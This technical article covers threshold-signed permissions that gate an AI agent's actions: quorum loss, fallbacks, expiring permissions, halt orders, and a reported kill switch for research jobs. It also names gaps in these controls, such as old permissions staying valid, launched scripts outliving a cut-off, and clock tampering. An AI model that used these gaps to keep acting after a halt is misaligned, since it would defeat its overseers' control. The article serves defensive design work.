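# Fail-closed and fail-operational design for threshold-signed authorisation of AI agents

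## Threshold-signed permissions for AI agents and what it means to lose a quorum

Threshold-signed authorisation limits what an AI agent can do by itself. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks by calling other software, for example to send an email, change a database or order a payment. The agent may prepare a consequential action, but the action goes ahead only with a permission that several independent key holders have signed together. In a t-of-n scheme, at least t of the n key holders must take part in signing. This protects the owner against one stolen key or one careless approver. It also adds a way for the whole system to stop, because nobody can issue a permission when fewer than t key holders can or will sign.

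The technique comes mostly from the custody of digital money. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) surveys 317 works on agents that transact on public ledgers. It traces the move towards shared signing to the fact that whoever holds a signing key on these ledgers controls the assets, and nobody can revoke that control. The survey lists irreversibility as a separate danger of connecting agents to such ledgers, since nobody can undo a final transaction. Other actions by agents have these features to a lesser degree. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer, though a deleted database may be gone for good.

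### One payment through a 3-of-5 cluster

Suppose a company lets an agent handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads an invoice for 40,000 euros, matches it to an order and writes a payment request containing the payee's account, the amount, the invoice number, a serial number and an expiry time. The agent holds no key, and it passes the request to a coordinator, a program that relays messages to and from the signers.

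Five signers in five places each hold one share of a signing key, and any three of them can sign (3-of-5). Each signer checks the request against its own records to see whether the order exists, whether the company has paid this account before, and whether the amount is within the agent's limit. Three signers that approve then exchange a few messages through the coordinator and produce one signature. The request and the signature together form the permission.

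The permission goes to the verifier, a component between the agent and the bank connection. The verifier holds the cluster's public key and no secret. It checks that the signature matches this exact request, that the expiry time has not passed and that no earlier payment used the same serial number. If all three checks pass, it releases the payment.

The five signers offer protection only if every route from the agent to the bank passes through the verifier. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this requirement complete mediation, which means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. The paper also asks designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind it may have changed.

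The verifier can check a signature without contacting the signers. A permission that three of the five signers issued at nine o'clock still verifies at ten, even if all five went offline at half past nine. Losing the quorum therefore prevents new permissions from being issued but leaves existing ones in force until they expire or someone cancels them.

### Signatures, shares and joint signing

A digital signature lets anyone with a public key check that a message was signed with the matching secret key. In the Schnorr scheme, a common kind, the secret key is a number s and the public key is P = s·B. B is a fixed public element of a mathematical group in which computing s·B from s is easy but recovering s from s·B is infeasible. To sign a message m, the signer picks a fresh random number r and computes R = r·B. The signer then computes c = H(R, P, m), where H is a hash function, which turns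 any data into an unpredictable number. Finally, the signer computes z = r + c·s, and the signature is the pair (R, z). The verifier tests whether z·B = R + c·P. If the agent changes even one digit of m after signing, c changes and the test fails.

Secret sharing splits a key among several holders so that losing one share doesn't destroy the key and stealing one doesn't reveal it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial instead. For a 3-of-5 rule, the polynomial is a quadratic whose value at zero is the secret and whose other coefficients are random, and each holder receives its value at a different nonzero point.

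In a small example, the secret is 7, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17, and the polynomial is f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x². The five shares, f(1) to f(5), are 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11. Three points determine a quadratic, so any three holders can recover the secret, f(0). Holders 1, 2 and 3 compute 3·15 − 3·16 + 10 = 7. Two holders learn nothing about the secret, because for each of its 17 possible values, exactly one curve with that value at 0 passes through their two points. The same argument holds for real keys, which use primes with more than seventy digits.

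A threshold signature combines the two ideas. The answer z = r + c·s only multiplies the key s by c and adds r, so each signer can apply its own share and nobody has to assemble s. Signer i contributes a random part plus c times its share times a public multiplier (3, −3 and 1 in the toy case). The contributions add up to a valid z only if the set is complete. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a widely cited version. The signers publish commitments to their random values in the first round and send their contributions in the second. Each signer uses two random values instead of one, which blocks forgeries that worked against earlier schemes.

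Standards are at an early stage. The document by Connolly and colleagues is informational, not a standard. NIST, the US standards institute, issued a call for threshold schemes in January 2026. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) requires their output to be interchangeable with that of an ordinary, single-key scheme. In September and October 2026, NIST was still hosting 24 preview talks from prospective submitters.

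### Three arrangements that look alike

People use "3-of-5" for systems that behave quite differently when signers go missing.

In a multi-signature scheme, each of the five signers has a complete key. The permission carries three separate signatures, which the verifier counts against a list of five public keys, and anyone can see afterwards who approved. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026), a preprint from the company EternaX Labs that promotes its own design, distinguishes between showing who approved, which a signature does, and showing that enough parties approved, which a threshold does. Multi-signature does both. Its weakness, according to Porechna, is that a stolen key remains usable until someone removes it from the verifier's list, whereas share holders in a threshold scheme can replace all their shares and keep the same public key.

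With a jointly produced signature, the verifier checks one signature under one public key. In the scheme Connolly and colleagues specify, that signature verifies exactly as a single signer's would. The mathematics of the key shares enforces the three-signer requirement, so the verifier neither holds a list of signers nor counts them. The signature alone does not show which three signers took part, so the company has to keep that record elsewhere.

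The last arrangement reassembles the key. Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share, and a signing device accepts any three cards, builds a temporary copy of the key, signs and destroys the copy. The device holds no secret between uses, but it holds the whole key while signing, and an intruder who reads its memory at that moment can sign alone from then on. Restoring a key from a split backup exposes it in the same way, even where daily signing is joint.

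Custodians also use a hybrid, described by Porechna, in which a rule engine checks the approvers' ordinary signatures and signs with one master key once enough have arrived. The final signature depends on that key and one piece of software, even though the system resembles a quorum from the outside. Either can be unavailable when all five approvers are available, and an attacker can target either directly.

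The verifier cannot distinguish a jointly produced signature from one made with a reassembled key, and this is the most awkward problem in designing emergency procedures. If the company wants permissions with weaker backing to count for less, it has to issue them under a separate public key or add some other mark that the verifier can check.

### People and machines as signers

A threshold counts shares regardless of whether people or servers hold them, so it can be met without human review. Saltzer and Schroeder used "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access and that leaves room for human judgement about whether the access is needed. Five servers that apply a written policy leave no room for that judgement. They do answer at night and in milliseconds, and they enforce a spending limit more reliably than a tired manager does. But if all five run the same policy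 code, a request crafted to get past one will get past all of them, and three signatures give no more protection against it than one.

If a cluster has five signers and needs three signatures, three machines and two people can authorise an action without any human involvement. With two machines and three people, every quorum includes at least one person, but the cluster is more likely to lose its quorum at weekends or when people are ill.

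Either kind of signer has to inspect what it signs. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers validate each message to avoid becoming signing oracles, which sign whatever they receive. They leave the method of validation to the application, and for an agent's requests that is the harder part, because a correctly formatted payment to a fraudster passes any check of form.

### How a quorum goes missing

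The 3-of-5 cluster can still produce fully valid signatures with one or two signers missing, but it loses its quorum when a third becomes unavailable. Four different events can cause that third loss, and each needs its own response.

Signers may be unreachable because a network link fails, a cloud provider has an outage, or two approvers are on the same flight. The shares still exist and will work again, so it is reasonable to wait if the payment can be delayed.

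If fire or a faulty upgrade destroys three of the five shares, the remaining two reveal nothing about the key, and it is permanently lost. The company must then create a new key and install the new public key in every verifier. Resharing, which issues new shares of the same key without assembling it, can't recover the old key because it requires three working shares. The company can therefore replace a lost signer this way only while at least three others remain.

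Signers who are online may read a request and refuse to sign it because they judge it wrong. This is not a failure. Shamir noted that a suitable choice of t and n gives a large enough majority the power to act and a large enough minority the power to block, and that this veto can paralyse a group. When an agent requests a payment, a refusal may be the cluster's most valuable output, and a fallback that treats it as an outage approves a payment the signers deliberately rejected.

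The operators may also have withdrawn signers because they were compromised. Suppose they find malware on three of the five machines. The three shares still work, so a quorum still exists mathematically, but the intruder may now control it. Waiting is dangerous in this case. The verifier has to stop accepting the old public key, even though the cluster can't provide a trustworthy signature to authorise the change.

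These events often look the same to the coordinator because in each case three signers did not answer in time. The signing protocol helps only a little. Connolly and colleagues describe how a coordinator can identify a signer that sends an invalid contribution, but they provide no way to identify one that declines to take part, and assume that the application will notice. Signers can reduce the ambiguity by sending an explicit, authenticated refusal with a reason, although a refusal that never arrives looks the same as any other missing answer. Anyone able to cut three network links can also make healthy signers appear to have failed, and can therefore exploit any rule of the form "after an hour without a quorum, accept less".

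### Fail-closed, fail-open and fail-operational

A system that cannot complete a check is fail-closed if it refuses the action and fail-open if it allows it. The preference for refusal goes back to a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults and credited E. Glaser with suggesting in 1965. Under this principle, access is denied unless it is permitted. They argued that a fault in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which someone quickly complains about, while a fault in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let people in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

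The argument is strong, but people now apply it more broadly than it supports. It concerns errors in design and programming, whereas quorum loss is an outage that can happen even to a perfectly designed mechanism. Saltzer and Schroeder treated surviving component failures as a matter of reliability, outside their subject. They did note that if an owner revokes access while someone is using a file, letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may cause severe disruption. The same problem arises when an agent is halfway through a chain of linked payments.

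Some aircraft and vehicle systems cannot safely shut down when a fault occurs, so engineers make them fail-operational, meaning that they keep providing their function after a fault, in full or in a defined reduced form. If an automatic landing system switches itself off just above the runway in fog, for example, the pilots may not see the ground in time to take over. Aviation engineers therefore distinguish fail-passive systems, which disconnect cleanly and hand control to the pilots, from fail-operational ones, which complete the landing after a single fault, usually by means of redundant channels that check one another. Similarly, a car without a mechanical steering link must be able to keep steering after a fault, perhaps with less power, until it has stopped.

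Both traditions rely on the notion of a safe state, a condition in which the agent and whatever it controls can remain without causing harm. Most supplier invoices can safely stay unpaid until tomorrow, so refusing to authorise payment leads to a safe state. But if an agent has bought one half of a hedged position, or regulates a cooling plant, refusing its next action may leave things worse than allowing it would.

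"Fail-safe" can have opposite meanings. A fail-safe electric door lock opens when the power goes out so that people can leave, but in security engineering, fail-safe defaults deny access unless it is explicitly permitted. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* uses a shop's emergency exit as its illustration: outsiders cannot enter by it, and insiders may use it only in an emergency. By analogy, a cluster that refuses every new payment can still leave open a route for stopping the agent.

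The terms also need to be applied to a specific layer of the system. When two of the five signers are down, the signing layer remains fail-closed because two shares cannot produce a signature, while the payment service stays fully operational through the other three signers. If a third signer drops out, signing stops, but the agent may continue a reduced service, reading invoices and drafting requests. The dangerous combination is a signing cluster that fails closed behind a payment gateway that lets requests through when the verifier times out, because requests can then pass unverified even though the cryptography is intact.

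### What the designer has to decide

Signing protocols leave the failure policy open. Connolly and colleagues require a failed session to abort without producing a valid signature, but do not specify what the surrounding system should do next. The company with the 3-of-5 cluster has to decide three things before it loses a quorum.

One question is whether to refuse an action when the quorum is lost. The answer can differ between actions because it depends on whether refusal leaves the system in a safe state, and for how long.

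Another question is whether to accept a weaker signature in the meantime, such as two signers for small amounts or a single emergency key. Shamir showed that the scheme itself can include such a path. If the president of the cheque-signing company holds three shares, the president can sign alone. This privilege is stated openly, so everyone can take it into account when deciding how far to trust a signature. A single-signer fallback, in which the verifier accepts one key when the quorum is unavailable, is harder to defend if it switches on silently, because the people relying on the three-signer rule do not learn that it has lapsed.

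The system also needs a way to stop agents and warn people while the cluster cannot sign. Agents can keep acting on outstanding permissions during that time, because those permissions still verify. A halt order that needs three signatures cannot be issued then. An alert is easier to provide because it only informs people of the fault and does not grant or remove any authority, so a single surviving signer or the coordinator can send one.

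## How the choice of threshold trades security against availability

In a t-of-n cluster, an attacker needs t signers to forge a permission and n − t + 1 signers to block all permissions, because the remaining t − 1 signers are one short of a quorum. The two counts add up to n + 1, so with a fixed number of signers, raising the threshold by one means the attacker needs one more signer to forge and one fewer to block. In a 3-of-5 cluster, the attacker needs three signers for either attack. In a 4-of-5 cluster, forging takes four signers and blocking takes two. In a 5-of-5 cluster, forging takes all five, but any single signer can block all permissions.

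*Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019) expresses these limits as tolerances. The key stays secret if up to t − 1 shares leak, and signing "ideally" continues with up to n − t signers missing. The qualification matters because some protocols also fail when a participating signer sends a wrong contribution. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) gives the same two numbers for multi-signature wallets, so the same limits apply whether signers hold shares of one key or each hold a complete key.

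An attacker who takes over a signer can make it sign or refuse, so each stolen key counts towards both the number needed to forge a permission and the number needed to block one. The attacker needs only the smaller of these numbers, which can never exceed (n + 1)/2 for n signers. Adding a fourth signer to a cluster of three therefore gives no extra protection against this attacker, because two stolen keys can forge permissions under a 2-of-4 rule and block them under a 3-of-4 rule. In *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, Eyal (2021) calculated the best rule for different numbers of keys and also found that, if theft was the only possible fault, adding a key to an odd number of keys did not lower the probability of failure.

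### Downtime and compromise in numbers

Suppose that each signer is down for a fraction p of the time, independently of the others. The cluster is unavailable whenever at least n − t + 1 signers are down at once. The probability that exactly k of n signers are down is C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k signers out of n. Adding up the cases that matter gives

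unavailability = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from n − t + 1 to n.

If an attacker controls each signer with probability q, again independently, the same reasoning gives the probability that the attacker controls a quorum:

compromise = Σ C(n, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from t to n.

If each signer in a 3-of-5 cluster is independently down with probability p = 1%, the probability that exactly three are down is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or 9.80 in a million. Including the cases where four or five are down raises the total to 9.85 in a million. The cluster is therefore unavailable for about 5 minutes a year, compared with 3.65 days for a single signer. If each signer is also independently compromised with probability q = 1%, the probability that an attacker can forge a signature is the same 9.85 in a million, because forging and blocking both take three signers.

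| Rule | Signers needed to forge | Signers needed to block | Downtime per year | Compromise probability, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 1 | 1 | 5,256 minutes | 10,000 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 157 minutes | 298 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 5 minutes | 9.85 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 515 minutes | 0.05 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 25,760 minutes | 0.0001 |
| 4-of-6 | 4 | 3 | 10 minutes | 0.15 |

Going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 cuts both the compromise probability and the downtime about thirtyfold, but it requires adding two signers. Going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 trades availability for security, since it cuts the compromise probability by a factor of 200 but multiplies the downtime by 100. The table also shows that the ratio t/n is a poor summary of a cluster. The 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 rules both require two thirds of the signers, but the larger cluster has a fifteenth of the downtime and about a two-thousandth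 of the compromise probability.

The two percentages measure different things. Brandão and co-authors separate availability, the share of time during which a security goal holds, from reliability, the probability that it never fails. Downtime belongs with availability because it ends when a signer comes back. A leaked key stays leaked, so q must be stated for a given period and grows with the length of that period. If q is 1% a year and the company never changes the shares, each signer has a 4.9% chance of having leaked after five years, and the compromise probability of the 3-of-5 cluster rises to about 0.11%, over a hundred times the one-year figure. If the company reshares every year and the signers erase their old shares, the five-year total stays near 49 in a million, because an attacker can't combine shares stolen in different years.

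Nobody has established that 1% is the right figure for either fault. Eyal calls user studies of key faults "critically missing", and his own probabilities are assumptions too. The table is much more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how any real cluster will perform.

### Weighing a forgery against a delay

*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) chooses the threshold τ = t/n that minimises the owner's expected loss. It assumes that the owner can gather enough keys with probability 1 − aτ²/2, and an attacker with probability 1 − bτ²/2. The owner loses the whole sum when locked out, and loses it half the time when both sides can sign. The expected loss is smallest at τ = √(1/a − 1/b). With the paper's illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 2.5, the best threshold is 0.77, close to a 4-of-5 rule.

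Perhaps surprisingly, the best threshold in the model rises when a company protects its keys better, for example by moving them into safes. A larger b means that each additional required key hinders the attacker more, while the burden on the owner stays the same. Making keys easier for the owner to keep, for example by engraving them on fireproof titanium, lowers a and also raises the best threshold.

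The model suits Bitcoin better than it suits most AI agents. It sets the lock-out loss at the full value of the funds, because bitcoins can't be recovered without enough keys. When an agent can't get an invoice signed, the result is usually just a delay. In the table, moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 adds 510 minutes of downtime a year and lowers the yearly probability of a forgery by 9.8 in a million. On this rough comparison, the move is worthwhile only if a forgery would do more harm than 52 million minutes of downtime. That harm equals 52 million euros if a minute of delay costs one euro, or 520,000 euros if it costs one cent. So 3-of-5 is the better rule for most payments if the 1% figures are roughly right and the faults are independent, though a company whose invoices can easily wait a day may reasonably prefer 4-of-5.

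A plain threshold is not always the best rule. Eyal's search of every combination of up to five keys found that 2-of-3 was best over a wide range of small fault probabilities. But with four keys, a theft probability of 1% or 2%, and similar loss and leak probabilities below 1%, the best wallet accepted one particular key plus any other, or the other three together. This is a 3-of-5 scheme in which one person holds two shares, a mild version of the privilege that Shamir gave the company president.

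### What a single-signer fallback costs

Now suppose the company worries about those 5 minutes a year and adds a fallback in which the verifier accepts a permission signed with any one of the five keys if three or more signers are down. The system is then almost never unavailable, because all five signers are down together only one ten-billionth of the time.

With the fallback, an attacker who can take three signers offline needs only one key to forge a permission. The probability that at least one of the five keys has leaked is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, against 9.85 in a million without the fallback, so a forgery is about 5,000 times as likely. The attacker can take the signers offline by cutting three network links, which requires no secrets and would only cause an outage without the fallback. By the same calculation as before, a fallback that saves 5 minutes of downtime a year is worth having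 only if a forged permission does less harm than about 106 minutes of downtime.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can cause a network outage at will. A thief who holds one key but cannot cause an outage has to wait for one. If each outage lasts an hour, 5 minutes of downtime a year means one outage every eleven or twelve years. The fallback is then nearly harmless, but the company would be relying on the attacker being unable to disrupt three machines, which is a much weaker guarantee than the attacker being unable to steal three keys.

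Restricting the fallback to one fixed key lowers the attacker's chance to about 1%, still some 1,000 times the original figure. If that key belongs to one of the five signers, the fallback reduces downtime only from 5.2 to 3.1 minutes a year, because at least three of the five signers are down when a quorum is lost, and the chosen one is among them at least 60% of the time. A separate sixth key, with its own 1% downtime, would reduce downtime to about 3 seconds a year but leave the attacker's chance at 1%. For the sixth key to add no more risk than the quorum already carries, the company would have to protect it about a thousand times better than the others, and it could then have used that key instead of the cluster. Accepting any two of the five keys is less risky, with a compromise probability of 0.098%, about 100 times the 3-of-5 figure.

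There is a reasonable argument for lowering a threshold over a period of years. Ray and Saraswathi also model an owner who gradually loses keys through neglect while an attacker's access fades too. The best design in that case starts with a high threshold and drops to a lower one after a time lock, a delay that the ledger enforces. If the attacker's access instead grows much faster than the owner's decays, the later threshold should be higher. A sudden outage of three signers is more like this second case, since it may be a sign of an attack.

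### Signers that fail together

These figures all assume that signers fail independently, but real signers share dependencies such as cloud providers and software. If all five signers run in the same cloud, and that cloud is down 0.1% of the time, it adds about 526 minutes of downtime a year to the 5 minutes from separate faults. Adding more signers in the same cloud, as in a 5-of-9 cluster, would not reduce those 526 minutes. A software bug that crashes every signer, or an administrator who can lock them all out, can also stop the whole cluster regardless of its size.

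Shared causes also make the fallback more dangerous. The verifier accepts a single stolen key for 526 minutes a year, almost nine hours, even if the attacker disrupts nothing.

The remedy is to limit how many signers depend on any one thing. If only two of the five signers run in that cloud, its failure leaves three, which is still a quorum unless one of those is also down. Total downtime falls from 531 minutes to about 21. In general, no single cause of failure should disable more than n − t signers, and no administrator, supplier or stolen credential should give control over more than t − 1. For a 3-of-5 cluster, both limits are two. If one administrator account controls three signers and an attacker has a 0.1% chance of taking it over, the probability of compromise rises from 9.85 in a million to about 1,010 in a million.

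Brandão and his colleagues recommend describing threshold systems partly by whether an attacker can compromise the signers through a common weakness, independently, or one after another. They list ways signers can differ, such as operating system, vendor, processor architecture, location and access control. They also warn that a cluster with a low threshold can be easier to attack than a single well-protected key, because every share is a target. A custody design pattern from Ethereum IPTF, last reviewed in April 2026, advises operators to isolate signers across "operational domains", as when a bank divides a 2-of-3 rule among compliance, operations and treasury.

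That same design places a single policy engine in front of the signers to check limits and permitted destinations. According to the pattern's threat model, a compromised or misconfigured engine can release signatures that break the rules. Raising the threshold doesn't reduce this risk, just as it doesn't help when five signers all run the same policy code.

How strongly faults correlate in practice is unknown. Eyal leaves correlation to future work, giving as examples two keys stored in the same place and two employees who defect together. His results and the binomial formulas are therefore best read as lower bounds on a given rule's downtime and risk.

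### Conflicting permissions and overlapping quorums

Two valid permissions can together exceed a limit even if each is within it. Suppose the agent has 100,000 euros left in its monthly budget and requests two payments of 60,000 euros at about the same time. The budget covers either payment but not both. If signers 1, 2 and 3 approve one while signers 3, 4 and 5 approve the other, the verifier receives two valid permissions with different serial numbers.

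Signer 3 took part in both and could have prevented this by remembering the earlier payment. Any two quorums share at least one signer if the threshold t is more than half the number of signers n. Two quorums have 2t places between them and only n signers to fill them, so at least 2t − n signers must belong to both. Two quorums in a 3-of-5 cluster therefore share at least one signer, while two in a 2-of-5 cluster may share none.

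A dishonest signer in the overlap will happily sign both payments. A signer whose operators restored it from an old backup may do the same innocently, because it has forgotten the earlier one. If up to f signers may behave this way, the cluster can rule out conflicting permissions only when the overlap must include at least one honest signer:

2t − n ≥ f + 1.

Those f signers may also refuse to answer, and the cluster should keep working without them. This requires

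n − t ≥ f, or equivalently t ≤ n − f.

Substituting the largest permitted t into the overlap condition gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f + 1. A system therefore needs at least four signers to tolerate one dishonest signer, with a 3-of-4 rule, and at least seven to tolerate two, with a 5-of-7 rule.

Any two quorums in the 3-of-5 cluster are guaranteed to share only one signer, so the cluster can rule out conflicting permissions only if f = 0. Two dishonest signers cannot forge a permission that no honest signer approved, but one is enough to get two incompatible permissions approved by honest signers who each see only one of them. Five signers satisfy n ≥ 3f + 1 for f = 1, but only with t = 4, which raises downtime in the worked example from 5 to 515 minutes a year. Adding a sixth signer and using a 4-of-6 rule is better, because any two quorums then share at least two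 signers and downtime is about 10 minutes a year.

Some clusters don't need this protection. For signers that can crash but never send false messages or lose their records, Brandão and his colleagues give the weaker requirement n ≥ 2f + 1, which 3-of-5 meets with two crashed signers. They also describe settings with reliable timing and signed messages in which agreement is possible with fewer honest participants, because each participant can compare what the others have signed before acting. A single verifier that keeps its own running total would also catch the double spending from the budget. The overlap rule matters when only the signers track spending, or when several verifiers each receive part of the traffic.

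### When the network splits

A network partition divides the signers into groups that can't exchange messages. If a 3-of-5 cluster splits three to two, only the group of three can continue to sign. If it splits into groups of two, two and one, no group can sign, although all five machines are healthy. A 4-of-5 cluster cannot sign even after a three-to-two split. In a 2-of-5 cluster, both sides of that split can sign, and neither receives the other's approvals.

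*Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2002) proves that no design can avoid this choice entirely. If the network can lose arbitrarily many messages, no system can guarantee both consistency and availability for a shared piece of data that clients can read and write. Consistency means that all operations appear to happen one at a time in a single order, and availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response.

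The proof assumes that the machines are split into two groups and that every message between the groups is lost. A client writes a new value to one group, and availability requires that the write finishes. Another client then reads from the other group, which must also respond but has not received the new value, so it returns the old one. Giving every machine a clock doesn't remove the impossibility, but it does let a machine stop waiting after a known delay. A system can therefore be consistent whenever messages arrive on time and return stale answers only when they do not.

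In an authorisation cluster, the remaining budget and the list of cancelled permissions are both such data. Cancelling a permission is a write, and a verifier's check that it still stands is a read. A verifier cut off from the signers must either refuse permissions it would normally accept or risk honouring one that the company has already cancelled. An expiry time limits how long that risk can last. Whether cancelling should need fewer signatures than granting is a separate choice, which belongs with the design of halts.

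The CAP theorem proves less than people often assume. University of Washington's *The CAP theorem*, a set of course notes, describes the usual slogan, "pick any two" of consistency, availability and partition tolerance, as a misinterpretation, and notes that people often go on to conclude that they must give up consistency. The proof does not favour that conclusion. Gilbert and Lynch themselves point out that quorum systems commonly keep consistency and stop responding under some failures, which is fail-closed behaviour. Their definition of availability is also stricter than most companies need, since it requires an answer from every working machine, including the two signers cut off in a three-to-two split. A client that can reach the other three still gets its permission, and existing signatures still verify on both sides of any split.

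### When some signers get the result and others do not

Another impossibility result concerns participants who quit partway through a joint computation. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that if half or more of the participants may be dishonest, they cannot in general toss a coin together fairly. A dishonest participant can bias the outcome by quitting when the emerging result looks unfavourable. More rounds of messages reduce this bias but never remove it. Therefore, no general method can guarantee fairness without an honest majority, meaning that the dishonest participants learn the result only if the honest ones do too.

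In joint signing, whoever receives the last contribution can complete the signature and withhold it from the others. Suppose that signers 1, 2 and 3 begin a session and that 2 and 3 are dishonest. Signer 1 sends its contribution, the others go silent, and signer 1 records a failed session, but signers 2 and 3 may now hold a valid permission. This can happen even though three of the cluster's five signers are honest, because two of the three in this session are dishonest.

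Under Cleve's result, the threshold still prevents forgery, so the dishonest pair can hold a signature only on a message that signer 1 examined and agreed to sign. The result does not imply that a cluster with a dishonest majority will stop working, because dishonest signers may find it convenient to cooperate. But if the company treats silence as proof that no permission exists and authorises the same invoice again under a new serial number, it may pay twice.

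## Stopping agents and raising alerts when the cluster cannot sign

If a halt order, like a payment permission, needs three of the cluster's five signers, losing three leaves the company unable to stop its invoice agent or grant it new permissions. The agent can still use the permissions it already has. The two remaining signers can't send a warning under the cluster's key either, because any message signed with that key needs three signers.

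### Permissions that lapse without renewal

An agent with an expiring permission loses its authority after a set time unless the quorum renews it. If the signers stop responding, the agent's authority runs out without anyone having to send a halt order that an attacker could intercept.

Suppose the company gives the agent a standing permission to pay approved suppliers up to 500 euros at a time. The permission lasts 10 minutes, and the signers renew it every 5. If the signers lose their quorum, the agent keeps its authority for between 5 minutes (if a renewal was about to happen) and 10 minutes (if one had just happened), with an average of 7.5 minutes.

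The agent can also keep working through short outages, provided the coordinator keeps retrying a failed renewal. An outage of less than 5 minutes never interrupts the agent, and one of more than 10 minutes always does. Between those limits, the result depends on when the outage starts in the renewal cycle, and an 8-minute outage interrupts the agent 60% of the time. In general, if a permission lasts L minutes and the signers renew it every R minutes, the agent keeps its authority for between L − R and L minutes after quorum loss, so outages shorter than L − R do not interrupt it.

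| Permission lasts | Renewed every | Authority left after quorum loss | Outages that pass unnoticed | Signing sessions per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes | under 30 minutes | 48 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 to 10 minutes | under 5 minutes | 288 |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 9 to 10 minutes | under 9 minutes | 1,440 |
| 2 minutes | 1 minute | 1 to 2 minutes | under 1 minute | 1,440 |

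A shorter authorisation lifetime reduces both the exposure and the tolerance for outages. Renewing more often restores some of that tolerance without raising the maximum exposure, but it requires more signing sessions.

A time limit alone doesn't cap the damage. A misbehaving agent that sends one 500-euro payment every second could spend 300,000 euros in 10 minutes. The permission should therefore also set a spending limit, say 2,000 euros. The verifier deducts each payment from this limit, and each renewal resets it. The agent can then spend at most 2,000 euros after quorum loss, however fast it works.

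Machines should handle frequent renewals, because no person will approve 288 a day. If every quorum includes a person, the company could have people sign a mandate that lasts a month and let a separate group of machines renew the 10-minute permission. The verifier would require both. The machines should check something before each renewal, such as whether any signer has reported a problem, because a renewal without a check shows only that the machines are running.

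Expiry also lets an attacker who cuts off three signers halt the agent within 10 minutes, whereas before the attacker could only block new permissions. Three honest signers can also halt the agent by refusing to renew. One or two worried signers can't, and even three may have to wait 10 minutes, so the company also needs a halt order.

### Clock error

The expiry time is only as accurate as the verifier's clock. If the signers set an expiry of 9:10 and the verifier's clock is a minute slow, the permission lasts until 9:11. If the clock is a minute fast, the permission lapses at 9:09 and the agent can tolerate an outage of only 4 minutes. If the signers' clocks may also be wrong by a minute, the errors can add up, so the agent may keep its authority for up to 12 minutes, or an outage of just over 3 minutes may interrupt it.

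Anyone who can keep setting the verifier's clock back can keep a permission valid indefinitely. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes an authorisation layer for robots whose plans come from a language model. Its security guarantees assume that no attacker can modify the clock.

The verifier can avoid comparing clocks. It sends a fresh random number with each renewal request and starts a timer. The signers include that number in the renewed permission, and the verifier counts 10 minutes from when it sent the request. An attacker can't reuse an old renewal because it contains a different number. The timing now depends only on the timer's speed, and a timer that is wrong by one part in ten thousand drifts by 0.06 seconds in 10 minutes. A verifier that restarts and loses its timer should refuse everything until it receives a new renewal.

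### A deployed system that stops on silence

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for its own research. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), every research job has an identifier, and the engine that runs the model checks with a central service called Control Room that the job may continue before answering a request. Engines store recent approvals to handle the traffic, so a job can continue for up to 35 seconds after the order to stop it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that if Control Room fails or someone attacks it, the engines block all requests until it returns. That rule already covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other work within days.

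A stored approval works like a very short-lived permission. OpenAI wants to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, which would presumably also remove any tolerance for brief service interruptions.

Control Room cuts off a job's access to the model but does not necessarily end the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's own process may keep running, so a script that the agent launched earlier could still do harm. CIOL adds that OpenAI had released no independent test results or figures on false alerts. Because Control Room is one central service, it provides no evidence about how several signers behave. It does suggest that refusing requests by default is practical at high volume, at least where the main harm from a refusal is interrupted research.

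### Halting with fewer signers

The main argument for requiring fewer signers to halt the agent than to authorise it is that a thief who steals a halt key can only stop work, whereas one who steals a permission key can take money.

One or two signers can't use the cluster's key, so each needs an ordinary signing key for halt orders. The verifier keeps a list of the matching public keys and uses them only to check halt orders. Porechna's custody design already separates keys in a similar way. Each member signs approvals with an ordinary key and can store its share of the threshold secret elsewhere, so stealing the ordinary keys is generally not enough to authorise a new operation. The exception is an operation that members whose keys were stolen have already partly approved. Porechna recommends freezing these operations as soon as anyone discovers the theft, and a low halt threshold would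 make the freeze faster.

The following figures use the same binomial method and 1% assumptions as before.

| Signers needed to halt | Chance that an attacker can order a false halt | Time per year when no halt is possible | Chance that a halt is possible after quorum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 0.003 seconds | 99.999% |
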